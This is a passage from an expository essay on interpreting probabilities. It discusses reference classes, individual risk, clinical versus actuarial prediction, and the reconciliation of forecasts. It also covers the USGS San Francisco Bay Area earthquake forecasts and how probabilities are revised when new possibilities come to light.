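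In 1977 the philosopher Wesley Salmon set a stricter standard, requiring reference classes to be homogeneous, meaning that no further division of the class changes the rate of the outcome. Von Mises had similarly required that his collectives contain no exploitable pattern. But Roth and Tolbert point out that no finite amount of data can confirm homogeneity, because it concerns every possible division.

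### Angelina Jolie's 87 per cent

In May 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in the *New York Times* about her decision to have a preventive double mastectomy. She carried a faulty BRCA1 gene, and her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87 per cent, "although the risk is different in the case of each woman". Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, found the apparent source on the website of Myriad Genetics, a company that sells genetic tests. The website gave the risk of developing breast cancer by age seventy as "up to 87%" for people with a mutation in either BRCA1 or BRCA2. That figure describes a class of people, and "up to" makes it an upper limit.

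The statistician Dawid considered what would justify treating the risk found in data on other people as Angelina Jolie's own risk. On a frequency interpretation, Jolie and the people in the data would have to be identical in all relevant characteristics. On a belief interpretation, it is enough to judge them exchangeable, but a doctor who knows Jolie's family history and general health may know too much about her to make that judgement.

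In practice, people estimate a person's risk by choosing a few characteristics, such as age, sex and smoking, and using the rate among those who share all of them. Dawid calls this an "individualized" risk to distinguish it from a truly individual one. He thinks it can be extremely useful, but it depends on which characteristics are chosen. He sees little evidence that the rate would settle at a true or "deep" risk for the person as the list grew. Such evidence would be hard to get, because fewer people match a longer list, until only the person in question remains. Even for a coin toss, enough detail might make the outcome predictable, so that its probability would be 0 or 1.

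Even with unlimited data, it can be unclear which situations to count as repetitions. In another of Dawid's examples, a student called Karl is about to take a statistics examination. Suppose Karl fails 10 per cent of his other examinations, while 40 per cent of other students fail statistics. Each figure is a reasonable measure of his risk if one ignores the other. A better forecast would combine Karl's ability with the difficulty of the paper, but Dawid notes that how to do this is far from obvious. A third figure could come from letting Karl sit the paper many times. But if each failure damages his confidence and makes the next more likely, his long-run failure rate depends partly on luck in the early attempts, which makes it a doubtful measure of his risk on the first attempt.

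Dawid concluded that objective individual risks do not exist, though he did not want to abandon the term. A forecaster can still state a probability relative to specified information and check a long series of such forecasts against what happened. He suggested that a statute could list the characteristics forecasters should take into account for parole decisions.

### Allport and Meehl on actuarial prediction

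Psychologists had argued over the same question in the 1940s. Gordon Allport (1942) imagined that 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes offend again. He thought it a fatal mistake to infer that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 per cent chance of reoffending. He believed that the delinquent was certain either to reoffend or to go straight, and that someone who knew all the causes could say which, barring accidents. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill took the opposite side in 1952. He argued that if every patient is unique, doctors have no basis for treatment either, because they too rely on what happened to earlier patients.

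Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, made the quarrel testable by asking whether a clinician or a statistical rule is right more often when both use the same information about a person to predict an outcome with only a few possible values. In his 1954 book he concluded that the rules were seldom worse than clinicians and often better, and later research has supported this. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, cites a 2000 review of 136 such comparisons. Mechanical rules were clearly better in 46 per cent of them and clinicians in fewer than 6 per cent, and most of the rest were close.

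Meehl knew that a clinician may notice something the rule leaves out. A table might show that a professor goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but nobody would rely on it this Friday after learning that he has a broken leg. Meehl replied that clinicians who claim to recognise exceptions do so repeatedly, so one can count how often they are right, which in effect puts the exceptions into a reference class of their own.

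Recht argues that this way of keeping score decides the contest in advance. Suppose each forecast receives a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a proportion q of the people with the same recorded data reoffend, and a forecaster gives all of them probability p, the average score is

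q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

If everyone in a group gets the same forecast, the average squared error is lowest when that forecast equals the group's rate. For Allport's delinquents, a forecast of 80 per cent for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.16, and a forecast of 100 per cent gives 0.2. A psychologist who knew all the causes and could tell the two kinds of delinquent apart would have an error of 0.

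Allport and Meehl can both be right. Using the group rate is the best policy for someone who must make many forecasts from the same limited file, even if each delinquent's future is already certain. But the calculation takes the contents of the file as given, and an agency that also recorded school attendance would sort the same delinquents into different groups and get different rates. Recht adds that statistical rules go out of date as populations change, and that people affected by a decision care more about what it does to them than about the average.

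### Why equally accurate models can disagree

Statistical models sort people into groups automatically, and different models sort them differently. Chang and colleagues report on a study of three validated scores for coronary heart disease risk that help doctors decide who should take aspirin. The scores use similar risk factors but come from different datasets. For at least 60 per cent of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used.

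Accuracy does not settle such disagreements, because it is an average over many people. In the following invented example, a population has four groups of equal size. Model 1 uses only age and Model 2 uses only smoking. Each gives the correct rate for the two classes it distinguishes.

| Group | Actual rate | Model 1 (age) | Model 2 (smoking) | Both models after reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
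| Young non-smokers | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Young smokers | 30% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Older non-smokers | 30% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Older smokers | 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Both models are wrong by ten percentage points in every group, so they have the same Brier score, 0.2. Yet a young smoker's risk is 20 per cent in one model and 40 per cent in the other.

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, showed how to use the disagreement to improve the models. Their procedure finds the people for whom the two forecasts differ by more than a chosen margin, ε. It splits them by which model gives the higher forecast, then compares each model's average forecast in each set with the actual rate. The two averages differ, so at least one must be wrong. Here the actual rate among young smokers is 30 per cent, so both models are wrong, and the procedure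 shifts both forecasts to 30 per cent. It does the same for older non-smokers. The models then agree about everyone, and their Brier score falls to 0.195. Neither model could have improved while it used only one characteristic, but the revised models use both.

This works for any two models. Suppose they differ by more than ε for at least a share α of the population. One of the two sets then contains at least α/2 of the population, and on that set at least one model's average prediction differs from the actual rate by more than ε/2. Correcting an average error of size d for a share s of the population lowers the Brier score by sd², so each correction lowers it by at least (α/2)(ε/2)², or αε²/8. The score cannot fall below 0, so the corrections must end, and they end only when the models nearly agree about nearly everyone. Roth and Tolbert estimate that it would take on the order of 34,000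 records to bring two fairly good models within five percentage points of each other for 95 per cent of people.

Two models can agree and both be wrong. In the table, both models started with the same wrong forecasts for young non-smokers and older smokers, and the procedure never corrected these forecasts because the models did not disagree about them. Roth and colleagues stress this limit with an example in which either every day has a 50 per cent chance of rain, or God decided at random, before time began, which days would certainly be wet and which dry. No record of past weather could distinguish the two possibilities.

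The procedure also doesn't resolve every person's case. If two models agree about 99 per cent of the population, a person named Kasey may be in the other 1 per cent, and Roth and colleagues can then tell him nothing about his true probability. They suggest that such cases are rare enough that an institution could send them to a panel of experts, or use whichever forecast favours Kasey.

Finally, both sides have to accept the same data, or at least the same way of sampling it. In Shonubi's case, this was the point in dispute. Choosing a population to sample from means choosing a reference class, and someone has to do that before the procedure can begin. Chang and colleagues present reconciliation as a solution to the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert claim only that it prevents widespread disagreement between models, and say that it does not solve the problem for a single person.

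### Is there a correct class to find?

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On this view, every probability comes from a prediction method, which consists of an abstraction and a rule. The abstraction describes the situation using only some of its features, and the rule turns that description into a number.

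Höltgen applies this even to casinos. Gamblers who describe a roulette wheel only as symmetrical will give every number the same probability. In the 1960s the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than equal probabilities did, and used it in casinos. They could tell apart spins that the other players treated as repetitions of the same experiment.

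Hájek makes probability relative to a class. Höltgen replies that a class is not enough to fix a number, because two mortality tables can give different rates for consumptive Englishmen aged fifty. The number also depends on the rule used to get it from the description. Jolie's doctors described her as a woman with a particular mutation and, presumably, looked up a rate. Höltgen thinks they were entitled to call the result her risk, but adds that their method constructed the number and another method could have produced a different one. If the risk was never a property of Jolie herself, there was no correct class that the doctors failed to find.

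This removes the metaphysical problem, but the epistemic problem of choosing between methods remains. Höltgen recommends choosing a method by its calibration on the sets of cases that matter to the user. An insurer with thousands of policies can do this, but someone choosing a treatment for breast cancer makes only a few such decisions, and Höltgen concedes that calibration on so small a set is too much to expect.

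## When can a past rate be read as a probability?

Even when everyone agrees which cases to count, the resulting rate describes only cases that have already happened. Anyone who uses it as a probability for the next case also assumes something about how such cases come about.

Stark (2022), in *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain*, illustrates this assumption with two questions. If one person in your group of 100 will die next year, what is the chance that it is you? If one person in your group of 100 is named Philip, what is the chance that it is you? Both involve a rate of one in a hundred, but the answer to the first seems to be 1 per cent, while the second seems silly.

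Stark, a statistician, argues that the answer to the first question depends on how the victim is selected. If an executioner draws lots, each member of the group has a 1 per cent probability of dying. If the executioner shoots the tallest person, nothing is random, because each member either is or is not the tallest, just as each either is or is not called Philip.

The two questions also differ because you know your own name but may not know how the executioner chooses. A stranger who had to guess which of the 100 was Philip could sensibly have a credence of 1 per cent for each of them. But the example still shows that a rate of one in a hundred can exist without a chance process, and then the rate is not a probability on a frequency or propensity interpretation.

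A calculation that starts with rates can end with probabilities only if someone has assumed along the way that something is random. Stark names this general point after his colleague David Freedman, who used to say that nobody can pull a rabbit from a hat unless someone has put one in it.

### Chance, stability and dependence

People sometimes create randomness themselves, by shuffling cards or drawing a random sample. According to quantum mechanics, radioactive decay is random by nature. But a rate can also be regular when no chance is involved. In much of the world the sun rises before six o'clock on roughly half the days of the year, but that doesn't mean it has a 50 per cent chance of doing so tomorrow.

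The hydrologist Klemeš, whom Stark quotes, complained in 1989 that his colleagues automatically treated past frequencies as present probabilities, a habit he called "the greatest plague of contemporary statistical and stochastic hydrology". Anyone can draw a histogram of past values, but it represents a probability distribution only if a random mechanism produced those values. Klemeš added that people who treat frequencies this way rule out in advance that the record contains a signal, such as a trend. He thought they did it because they could not otherwise state any probabilities.

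Strictly speaking, a coin toss is not random either, since someone who knew exactly how the coin left the hand could work out how it would land. Stark accepts that people may still model tosses as random, because the model implies predictions they can check, such as the number of heads or the lengths of runs. Enough tosses would show that the usual model is slightly wrong, since a coin lands with the same side up as at the start about 51 per cent of the time. For most purposes this error is too small to matter. A random model is adequate if the outcomes pass the tests it implies, to the accuracy the user needs.

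The probability also has to stay the same from trial to trial. If it was 0.4 in the first half of a long record and 0.2 in the second, the overall rate will be close to 0.3, which was never the probability. Émile Borel gave human mortality as an example, in a passage that Ivanenko and Labkovsky quote. Medicine and hygiene have lengthened lives, so the death rate over several centuries does not estimate one fixed probability.

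If the trials are random and the probability is constant, the rate is an unbiased estimate of that probability, meaning that it would be right on average over many such records. Working out how far off a single record is likely to be also requires knowing how the trials depend on each other. Stark describes a consultant's model of birds that fly into turbines at the Altamont Pass wind farm in California. In effect, each approaching bird tosses a biased coin, independently of the others, to decide whether to hit the blades. But some birds of prey fly in groups, so their collisions may not be independent.

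Suppose that 100 birds each have a 10 per cent chance of hitting a turbine. If their outcomes are independent, the share that hit it has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9/100), or 3 percentage points. If they fly in ten independent flocks of ten, and all the birds in a flock hit or miss together, the standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9/10), or about 9.5 points. The expected share is 10 per cent in both cases. An analyst who wrongly assumed that the birds were independent would calculate a standard deviation about a third of the correct one.

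### Frequencies that never settle

Statistical stability is the tendency of relative frequencies to settle as trials accumulate. Some series lack it however long they run. One example is the series of doubling blocks mentioned earlier, which consists of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on. The counts at the end of each block are as follows.

| Trials so far | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 | 127 |
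|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones so far | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 21 | 21 | 85 |
| Share of ones | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.714 | 0.333 | 0.677 | 0.333 | 0.669 |

Every block of zeros is twice as long as the block of ones before it, so the share of ones is exactly 1/3 whenever a block of zeros ends. Every block of ones after the first is twice as long as the block of zeros before it, so the share is slightly above 2/3 when such a block ends. The excess comes from the extra one at the start and shrinks as the sequence grows. Each swing between these values takes about twice as many trials as the last.

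A finite record cannot prove that a frequency will never settle, because the series might become regular later. It also cannot prove that a frequency has settled. For example, someone who looked only at trials 64 to 127 of this series would see only ones.

Ivanenko and Labkovsky represent such a series by the set of all probabilities from 1/3 to 2/3, and derive a decision rule from that set. For each action, find the largest expected loss under any probability in the set, then choose the action for which that loss is smallest. Suppose that each 1 in the series costs an uninsured person £1, and that insurance costs 60p per trial. Without insurance, the average loss per trial keeps returning to about 67p, so the rule recommends insurance. Someone who used the midpoint, 1/2, as the probability would expect to lose 50p per trial and would decline insurance.

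They prove that the worst figure is an exact boundary for long-run averages. The uninsured person's average loss will keep exceeding any amount below 66.7p, however long the trials continue, but will eventually stay below any amount above 66.7p. If the set contains only one probability, the rule means minimising the expected loss. If nothing is known about the outcomes, it means preparing for the worst one.

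The rule uses only the averages of a series, so the set of probabilities leaves out how the blocks are arranged. Anyone who noticed that arrangement could predict every trial and buy insurance only for the trials that come out as 1.

Peter Walley and Terrence Fine worked on a frequentist theory of upper and lower probabilities in 1982. Cuzzolin (2026), in *Statistical inference with belief functions*, counts their work among the frequentist methods for learning belief functions from data. A belief function gives an event a lower and an upper probability, and so corresponds to a set of ordinary probabilities. In work of this kind, the range can describe how frequencies behave rather than anyone's ignorance. People also use sets of probabilities for a different purpose, to represent a person's uncertain beliefs.

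### How the US Geological Survey arrived at 0.7

Large earthquakes raise all these difficulties at once. The San Francisco Bay Area lies between the Pacific and North American plates, which move past each other by about 39 millimetres a year. The faults between them stick for long periods while strain builds up in the rock, and earthquakes release it. In October 1999 the US Geological Survey (USGS) published a forecast for the region by dozens of scientists. USGS (1999) gave a probability of 0.70, with an uncertainty of 0.1, that at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more would occur there before 2030.

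The group began with a model of how the faults behave over thousands of years. It divided seven fault systems into nineteen segments, each of which could break alone or with its neighbours. The Hayward–Rodgers Creek fault, for example, has three segments in the model, which gives six possible ruptures: three single segments, two neighbouring pairs and all three together. Experts judged how much of a fault's movement each type of rupture accounts for. The group estimated each rupture's likely magnitude from its area.

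The model then had to include enough earthquakes to match the long-term movement of the faults. If a fault moves 10 millimetres a year on average, and 2 metres in each large earthquake, it needs a large earthquake about every 200 years. Some faults also creep without earthquakes, so the group asked experts to estimate how much of the movement is due to creep.

At many points the scientists disagreed or the data allowed several answers. The group gave each possible answer a weight that reflected expert opinion, and a computer combined different answers to generate many versions of the regional model. The group rejected about 40 per cent of the versions because their faults together moved faster or slower than the plates do, and continued until it had 2,000 versions.

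These versions gave average rates of rupture over the long term. To get from rates to a probability for the next thirty years, the group used three models of when earthquakes happen:

- A Poisson model, in which earthquakes occur at random times at a constant average rate, whatever has happened before.
- A renewal model, in which an earthquake resets a fault, and strain then builds up again until the next one.
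- A time-predictable model, in which the expected wait also depends on how far the fault slipped last time. The group could use it only for the San Andreas and southern Hayward faults.

The group also allowed for the great earthquake of 1906, which had reduced stress on many nearby faults. It then included a probability of 0.09 for large earthquakes on faults outside the seven systems. If these are independent of earthquakes on the seven systems, the probability of a large earthquake on the seven must be about 0.67, because 1 − (0.33 × 0.91) = 0.70. The last earthquake of the relevant size, at Loma Prieta in 1989, had broken a fault that nobody had previously recognised.

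### Which past rate?

The Poisson model makes it easiest to see how a rate becomes a probability. Suppose that earthquakes occur at an average rate of λ a year. Divide each year into n short intervals, and let each interval have a probability λ/n of containing an earthquake, independently of the rest. The probability of no earthquake in t years is then (1 − λ/n)ⁿᵗ, which approaches e^(−λt) as n grows. The probability of at least one is therefore

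1 − e^(−λt).

Both the constant λ and the independence of the intervals are assumptions. The probability calculated from the formula also depends heavily on which record is used to estimate λ. The Bay Area had earthquakes of magnitude 6.7 or more in 1838, 1868, 1906 and 1989. Only one of these fell between 1850 and 1905, and the USGS group estimated the rate for that period from the number of smaller earthquakes.

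| Past rate | Probability of at least one in 30 years |
|---|---|
| Count for 1838–1999: 4 in 162 years | 52% |
| USGS estimate for 1850–1877: 0.04 a year | 70% |
| USGS estimate for 1878–1905: 0.08 a year | 91% |
| Count for 1907–1999: 1 in 93 years | 28% |

The second row matches the official figure only by coincidence. With counts this small, chance alone could produce large differences between periods. But seismologists have a physical reason to think the underlying rate fell after 1906, and they do not know how long the decrease lasts.

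Building codes cover much rarer events. Stark reports that American codes generally require structures to withstand any shaking with at least a 2 per cent probability of occurring in fifty years. In a Poisson model, shaking at that threshold occurs about once in 2,475 years. The USGS group's catalogue of large Bay Area earthquakes begins only in 1836.

### Why Stark and Freedman rejected the standard readings

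In *What is the Chance of an Earthquake?* (2009), Stark and Freedman praised the care that had gone into the forecast but argued that no standard interpretation of probability applies to it. They called both the estimate and its margin of error "shaky".

The classical interpretation works for a die because its six faces are alike, but thirty years with a large earthquake and thirty years without one have no such symmetry.

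A frequency interpretation requires repetitions, and the years from 2000 to 2030 happen only once. One could instead count how many earlier thirty-year periods contained a large earthquake, but the result depends on the starting year. Four of the six periods from 1838 to 2017 contain one, which is 67 per cent and close to the official number, but only three of the six from 1840 to 2019 do. Six periods are also too few for a stable frequency, and the 1906 earthquake changed conditions partway through.

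On a belief interpretation, 0.7 would be somebody's credence. Stark objects that this changes the subject from geophysics to psychology. It is also unclear whose credence it would be. The USGS report describes "significant, defendable differences of opinion" among earth scientists, including members of the group. Its figure came from a long calculation that included many experts' weights, and none of them needed to be 70 per cent confident of the result. A reader who trusts the group could adopt 0.7 as a credence, but that would not explain what the group had measured.

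The margin of 0.1 has a similar problem. USGS calls it one standard deviation, a term many readers will know from opinion polls, where it describes how much random samples vary. Here it shows how much the answer varies across the modeling choices that the experts considered. The alternative models of the Bay Area are not a random sample, and Stark argues that the spread of such a collection cannot yield a confidence interval.

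Stark regards probability in earthquake forecasts as a metaphor. Forecasters treat each period as a card dealt from a deck in which most cards are blank and a few carry a magnitude. They argue about how many high cards the deck contains and how well it has been shuffled. He finds nothing in the physics of earthquakes to justify this model. A past rate of about one magnitude 8 earthquake per century in some region implies an annual probability of 1 per cent only if such earthquakes are random and their rate is constant. Even then, the past rate only estimates the probability. Earthquakes also cluster in space and time, which conflicts with the simplest version of the model.

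The same argument would count against a random model of coin tosses, which has no basis in fundamental physics either. But people have tested the coin model on huge numbers of tosses. The case against the Bay Area's 0.7 therefore depends mostly on whether anyone can test the models that produced it.

### The forecasts since 1999

The USGS put the probability of earthquakes of about magnitude 7 at 0.5 or more in 1988 and at 0.67 in 1990. The 1999 group noted that its own figure of 0.70 was hardly different. This agreement was partly luck, because adding faults and lowering the magnitude threshold should have raised the probability, while allowing for creep and the effects of the 1906 earthquake lowered it.

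In 2003, USGS's *Is a Powerful Quake Likely to Strike in the Next 30 Years?* gave a revised probability of 62 per cent for the years from 2003 to 2032. It also reported that this was an average over several theories of earthquakes, whose estimates ranged from 37 to 87 per cent.

That same year, Reasenberg, Hanks and Bakun (2003), in *An empirical model for earthquake probabilities in the San Francisco Bay region*, obtained just 42 per cent. They thought that existing stress models failed to explain the region's long quiet after 1906, so they extrapolated from changes in the observed rate. They concluded that the physics behind the timing of earthquakes was poorly understood, and advised using all credible models together, with suitable weights, rather than relying on their own figure.

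The official figure then rose again, to 63 per cent for the next thirty years in USGS's *2008 Bay Area Earthquake Probabilities* (2008) and then to 72 per cent in its *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (2016). Field, Biasi and colleagues built the model behind the 72 per cent figure. In *Long‐term time‐dependent probabilities for the third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF3)* (2015), they called the model approximate and advised users to judge case by case whether it suited their purpose.

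The newest estimate is 74.1 per cent, which USGS calculated at the request of the *San Francisco Chronicle*, according to Quarnstrom's *A Bay Area Earthquake Drought Has Increased the Probability of a Quake* (2026). The probability of a large earthquake on the San Andreas fault rose most, from 21.9 to 25.5 per cent. The increase occurred because no large earthquake had happened since the previous study, so stress had continued to build up. *Odds of major earthquake striking San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the seismologist Lucy Jones still regards the timing as unpredictable and says the next large earthquake could come tomorrow or in a hundred years.

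How a forecaster should revise the probability of an earthquake after quiet years depends on the model, not just the record. In a Poisson model with a known rate, the quiet years change nothing. In a model where strain builds up until a fault breaks, they raise the probability. But a forecaster who estimates the rate by counting past earthquakes will lower that estimate, because the count has stayed the same while the record has grown longer.

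As of early December 2026, the earthquake that was forecast in 1999 has not happened. Three earthquakes struck along the West Coast in one weekend at the end of November, but USGS did not consider them a sign that "the big one" was coming (Bradley, 2026, *Trio of weekend earthquakes not a precursor to 'the big one'*).

About 27 of the forecast's 30 years have passed without an earthquake. If the rate is constant, a 70 per cent chance of an earthquake in 30 years implies a chance of 0.3^0.9, or about 34 per cent, of none in 27 years, so the forecast may still be sound. A forecast of 42 per cent would have put that chance at about 61 per cent. The absence of an earthquake therefore supports the lower figure, but by a factor of less than two.

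### Can seismologists test their models?

Seismologists reply to Stark and Freedman that engineers and insurers have to make decisions about earthquakes whether or not philosophers can interpret the numbers. California's insurance code, for instance, requires earthquake insurance rates to be based on the "best available scientific information". Marzocchi and Zechar (2011), in *Earthquake Forecasting and Earthquake Prediction*, add that probabilities help to divide the work between scientists, who supply a probability, and officials, who compare it with a threshold they chose beforehand.

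Stark doubts that a probability is necessary for this. He suggests asking how best to spend, say, $10 million on strengthening a building, rather than how to give it a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century. He thinks people are better at ranking risks than at measuring them. His proposal would help an owner who already has a budget, but not an insurer who has to set a price.

Seismologists also reply that they can test some forecasts. In a prospective test, researchers fix their forecasts in advance and score them against later earthquakes, so nobody can adjust a model to fit the results. Marzocchi and Zechar describe one such test, the five-year Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models experiment in California, which compared several models of earthquake rates. A wider project, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, runs testing centres for such experiments. Preliminary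 results showed that forecasts of earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more improved when the models took smaller shocks into account.

Such results answer part of the objection by showing that some models capture a real pattern in where earthquakes occur, although a model can outperform other models and still describe the process badly. Stark cites evidence that a simple rule predicts earthquakes quite well. The rule is to expect another earthquake nearby within a certain number of days after any earthquake above a certain size. He objects that random models of earthquakes fit the data poorly and add nothing useful to such a rule.

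The tests provide much less evidence about the large earthquakes that people fear most. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, the number of earthquakes falls by a constant factor with each one-unit increase in magnitude. In the Bay Area this factor is about 8, so roughly one in 34 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more reaches 6.7. Any score therefore depends mostly on the smaller ones.

Seismologists disagree about whether the results carry over to large earthquakes. Some believe that large and small earthquakes follow the same laws, in which case success with the small ones is evidence about the large ones. Others believe that the largest earthquakes are different, and the official forecasts for California are based on this view. The forecasters combine scientific results by expert judgement because there are too few large earthquakes to test the whole forecast. Marzocchi and Zechar consider this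 reasonable because the official forecasts and the experiments serve different purposes and use different kinds of probability. They also warn that people can argue endlessly over what counts as the best available science, and that a more detailed model is not necessarily more accurate.

Pooling many regions would provide data on large earthquakes much faster. A hundred regions, each with an annual rate of 0.04, would together have about four a year, as many as the Bay Area has had since 1838. But the pooled count would test the Bay Area's own probability only if the regions were repetitions of the same experiment. Marzocchi and Zechar point out that anyone who believes the largest earthquakes are special cannot treat the regions this way, because no other place reproduces the conditions of the San Andreas fault.

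## What if the possible outcomes cannot all be listed in advance?

The USGS forecast had only two outcomes, a large earthquake before 2030 or none. Anyone can make a sample space complete by choosing one event and counting everything else as that event not happening. But many questions need a finer list, and whoever writes it may leave out a possible outcome.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) gives Columbus's search for a sea route to India as an example. He could consider reaching India, turning back or sinking, but he could not have listed the discovery of a new continent. Suppose an adviser at the Spanish court had given these three outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The new continent is not in the sample space, so the adviser's model gives it no probability, not even 0.

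Conditional probability cannot repair the model, because conditioning only removes outcomes and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the adviser hears that the ships did not sink, the probability of reaching India rises to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and that of turning back to 0.375, but nothing the adviser hears can add a fourth outcome. Listing a new continent with probability 0 would not have helped. P(A ∩ B) cannot exceed P(A), so if P(A) = 0, then P(A | B) is also 0 for every event B with a probability above 0.

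Omitting an outcome does less damage when people can repeat the conditions. If a die breaks in half, the players can add "breaks" to the list and count how often it happens in later throws. The adviser had no later trials to learn from, because the model was meant for a single voyage and failed on it.

### The catch-all hypothesis

Scientists have the same problem with theories. The statistician George Barnard raised it in a 1962 discussion, reprinted as *The "catch-all" factor* (Barnard, 2015). The probabilities of rival hypotheses add up to 1 only if the list is complete, and Barnard thought that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain the data.

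The philosopher Abner Shimony completed the list with a *catch-all hypothesis*, the hypothesis that nobody has yet thought of the correct one. He advised giving it a fairly high probability because this has often been true in the history of science.

The difficulty comes when evidence arrives. In the early nineteenth century, physicists disagreed about whether light consisted of waves or particles. In 1831 David Brewster pointed out that sunlight has dark lines in its spectrum after passing through certain gases. He could not see how waves would explain why a gas blocks one colour and transmits others that are almost identical. The particle theory, which he preferred, did not explain this either. Quantum physics, which neither side had conceived of, explained it in the twentieth century.

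Suppose a physicist in 1831 gave waves a probability of 0.5, particles 0.2 and "something else" 0.3. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. By Bayes's theorem, the new probability of each hypothesis is proportional to its old probability multiplied by its likelihood. If waves and particles both have a likelihood of 0.01, the result depends almost entirely on the likelihood of "something else".

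| Likelihood of "something else" | New probability of "something else" |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4% |
| 0.01 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 96% |

Nobody in 1831 could have known which row to use. "Something else" covers every theory that nobody had thought of, and the dark lines would be certain under some of these theories and impossible under others. In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), Salmon called the likelihood of the evidence under "something else" utterly intractable, because estimating it means guessing the future history of science.

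He proposed comparing only the theories that people have formulated. The ratio of two theories' new probabilities is the ratio of their old ones multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods, and the catch-all cancels out. In the example, the ratio of waves to particles stays at 5 to 2 in every row, since both explain the dark lines equally badly. But this comparison only ranks the two theories, so the physicist could not have learned from it that both were probably wrong.

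De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that catch-alls are not especially hard to assess. Suppose a friend who loves experimental literature gives you a wrapped book. You can reasonably expect something other than a novel or a collection of poems, even if you have no idea what else it might be. Likewise, physicists who know how many past theories have failed can be confident that the present ones will fail. The USGS group similarly allowed for large earthquakes on faults outside its model.

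These examples show that people can give a catch-all a reasonable probability when they know something about past surprises or their source. The examples do not supply the likelihood Salmon found missing, which is the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true. A long list of discarded theories gives people reason to expect a new one, but they cannot tell from the list whether the new one will explain dark lines.

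Once someone identifies a missing possibility, they can give it part of the catch-all's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* describes this for a newly discovered disease. Doctors who had given unlisted causes a probability of 10 per cent might give the new disease 4 per cent and leave 6 per cent for the causes still unlisted.

Adding hypotheses later can also weaken a standard guarantee about a Bayesian's predictions. If the true hypothesis is on the list from the start, with a probability above 0, then under certain conditions the predictions eventually agree with it. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded bayesianism* (2022) shows that one prominent method of adding hypotheses loses this guarantee, and offers another method that keeps a version of it.

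### Reverse Bayesianism

In 2013, Karni and Vierø published a theory that doesn't use a catch-all. They proposed that when people become aware of a new outcome, they should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. Suppose that A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4, and that a new outcome, C, gets 0.1. The old outcomes share the remaining 0.9 in the same proportions, so A gets 0.54 and B gets 0.36. Karni and Vierø call the rule *reverse Bayesianism* because ordinary conditioning undoes it. If C turns out to be impossible, A returns to 0.54/0.9 = 0.6.

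They derived the rule from assumptions about choice. One is that becoming aware of C should not change a person's preference between two options that have the same result if C happens. For example, suppose one bet pays £2 if A happens and another pays £3 if B happens. Before the discovery, both have an expected value of £1.20, so a person who cares only about expected value is indifferent between them. Neither pays anything if C happens, so the person should remain indifferent. Twice the new probability of A must then equal three times the new probability of B, so the ratio of A's probability to B's stays at 3 to 2.

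The rule does not determine how probable the new possibility is. Karni and Vierø replied that ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine people's initial probabilities either. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later worked on a more general version, in which a discovery can also rule out some of the old possibilities.

### Objections to keeping the ratios

Learning of a new possibility may be evidence for one old possibility over another. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of special relativity in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. Nineteenth-century physicists could ask whether people moving at different speeds would all measure the same speed of light, but nobody had thought of Einstein's theory, which implies that they would. Suppose a physicist gives "same speed" a probability of 0.1 and "different speeds" 0.9, then hears of the theory and gives it 0.3. If the older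 theories keep their relative probabilities, the remaining 0.7 divides into 0.07 for "same speed" and 0.63 for "different speeds". "Same speed" now has a total probability of 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37, so its ratio to "different speeds" has risen from 1:9 to 37:63.

Karni and Vierø can accept this result. Their rule for new outcomes applies to outcomes that exclude one another, and the odds of "an older theory with the same speed" against "an older theory with different speeds" are still 1:9. Steele and Stefánsson grant that the rule may be defensible in such a limited setting.

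Another of their examples is harder to accommodate. A cinema will show either a thriller or a comedy, in French or German, and you think the two genres equally probable. Then you realise the film's language might be easy or difficult. You think the owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, which you associate with thrillers. A thriller now seems more probable, although you have only divided the old outcomes more finely.

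A defender of the rule might say that you should have expected a thriller all along. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you could not have inferred this until you noticed that language varies in difficulty. The defender might instead say that you first add this distinction, keeping all ratios intact, and then revise your probabilities. Steele and Stefánsson see no reason for the second step, since you seem to learn nothing new in it.

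Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, compared two cases with the same formal structure. In one, you hear singing from the shower in a flat where Bob, a tenant, lives with his landlord. It then occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In the other, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You think the tails side always shows a lion, and then you discover that on some coins it shows Stonehenge. If the newcomer gets 0.2 in both cases, these are the natural results:

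| Case | First old outcome | Second old outcome | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower, before | Landlord 0.5 | Bob 0.5 | – |
| Shower, after | Landlord 0.4 | Bob 0.4 | Other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin, before | Heads 0.5 | Lion 0.5 | – |
| Coin, after | Heads 0.5 | Lion 0.3 | Stonehenge 0.2 |

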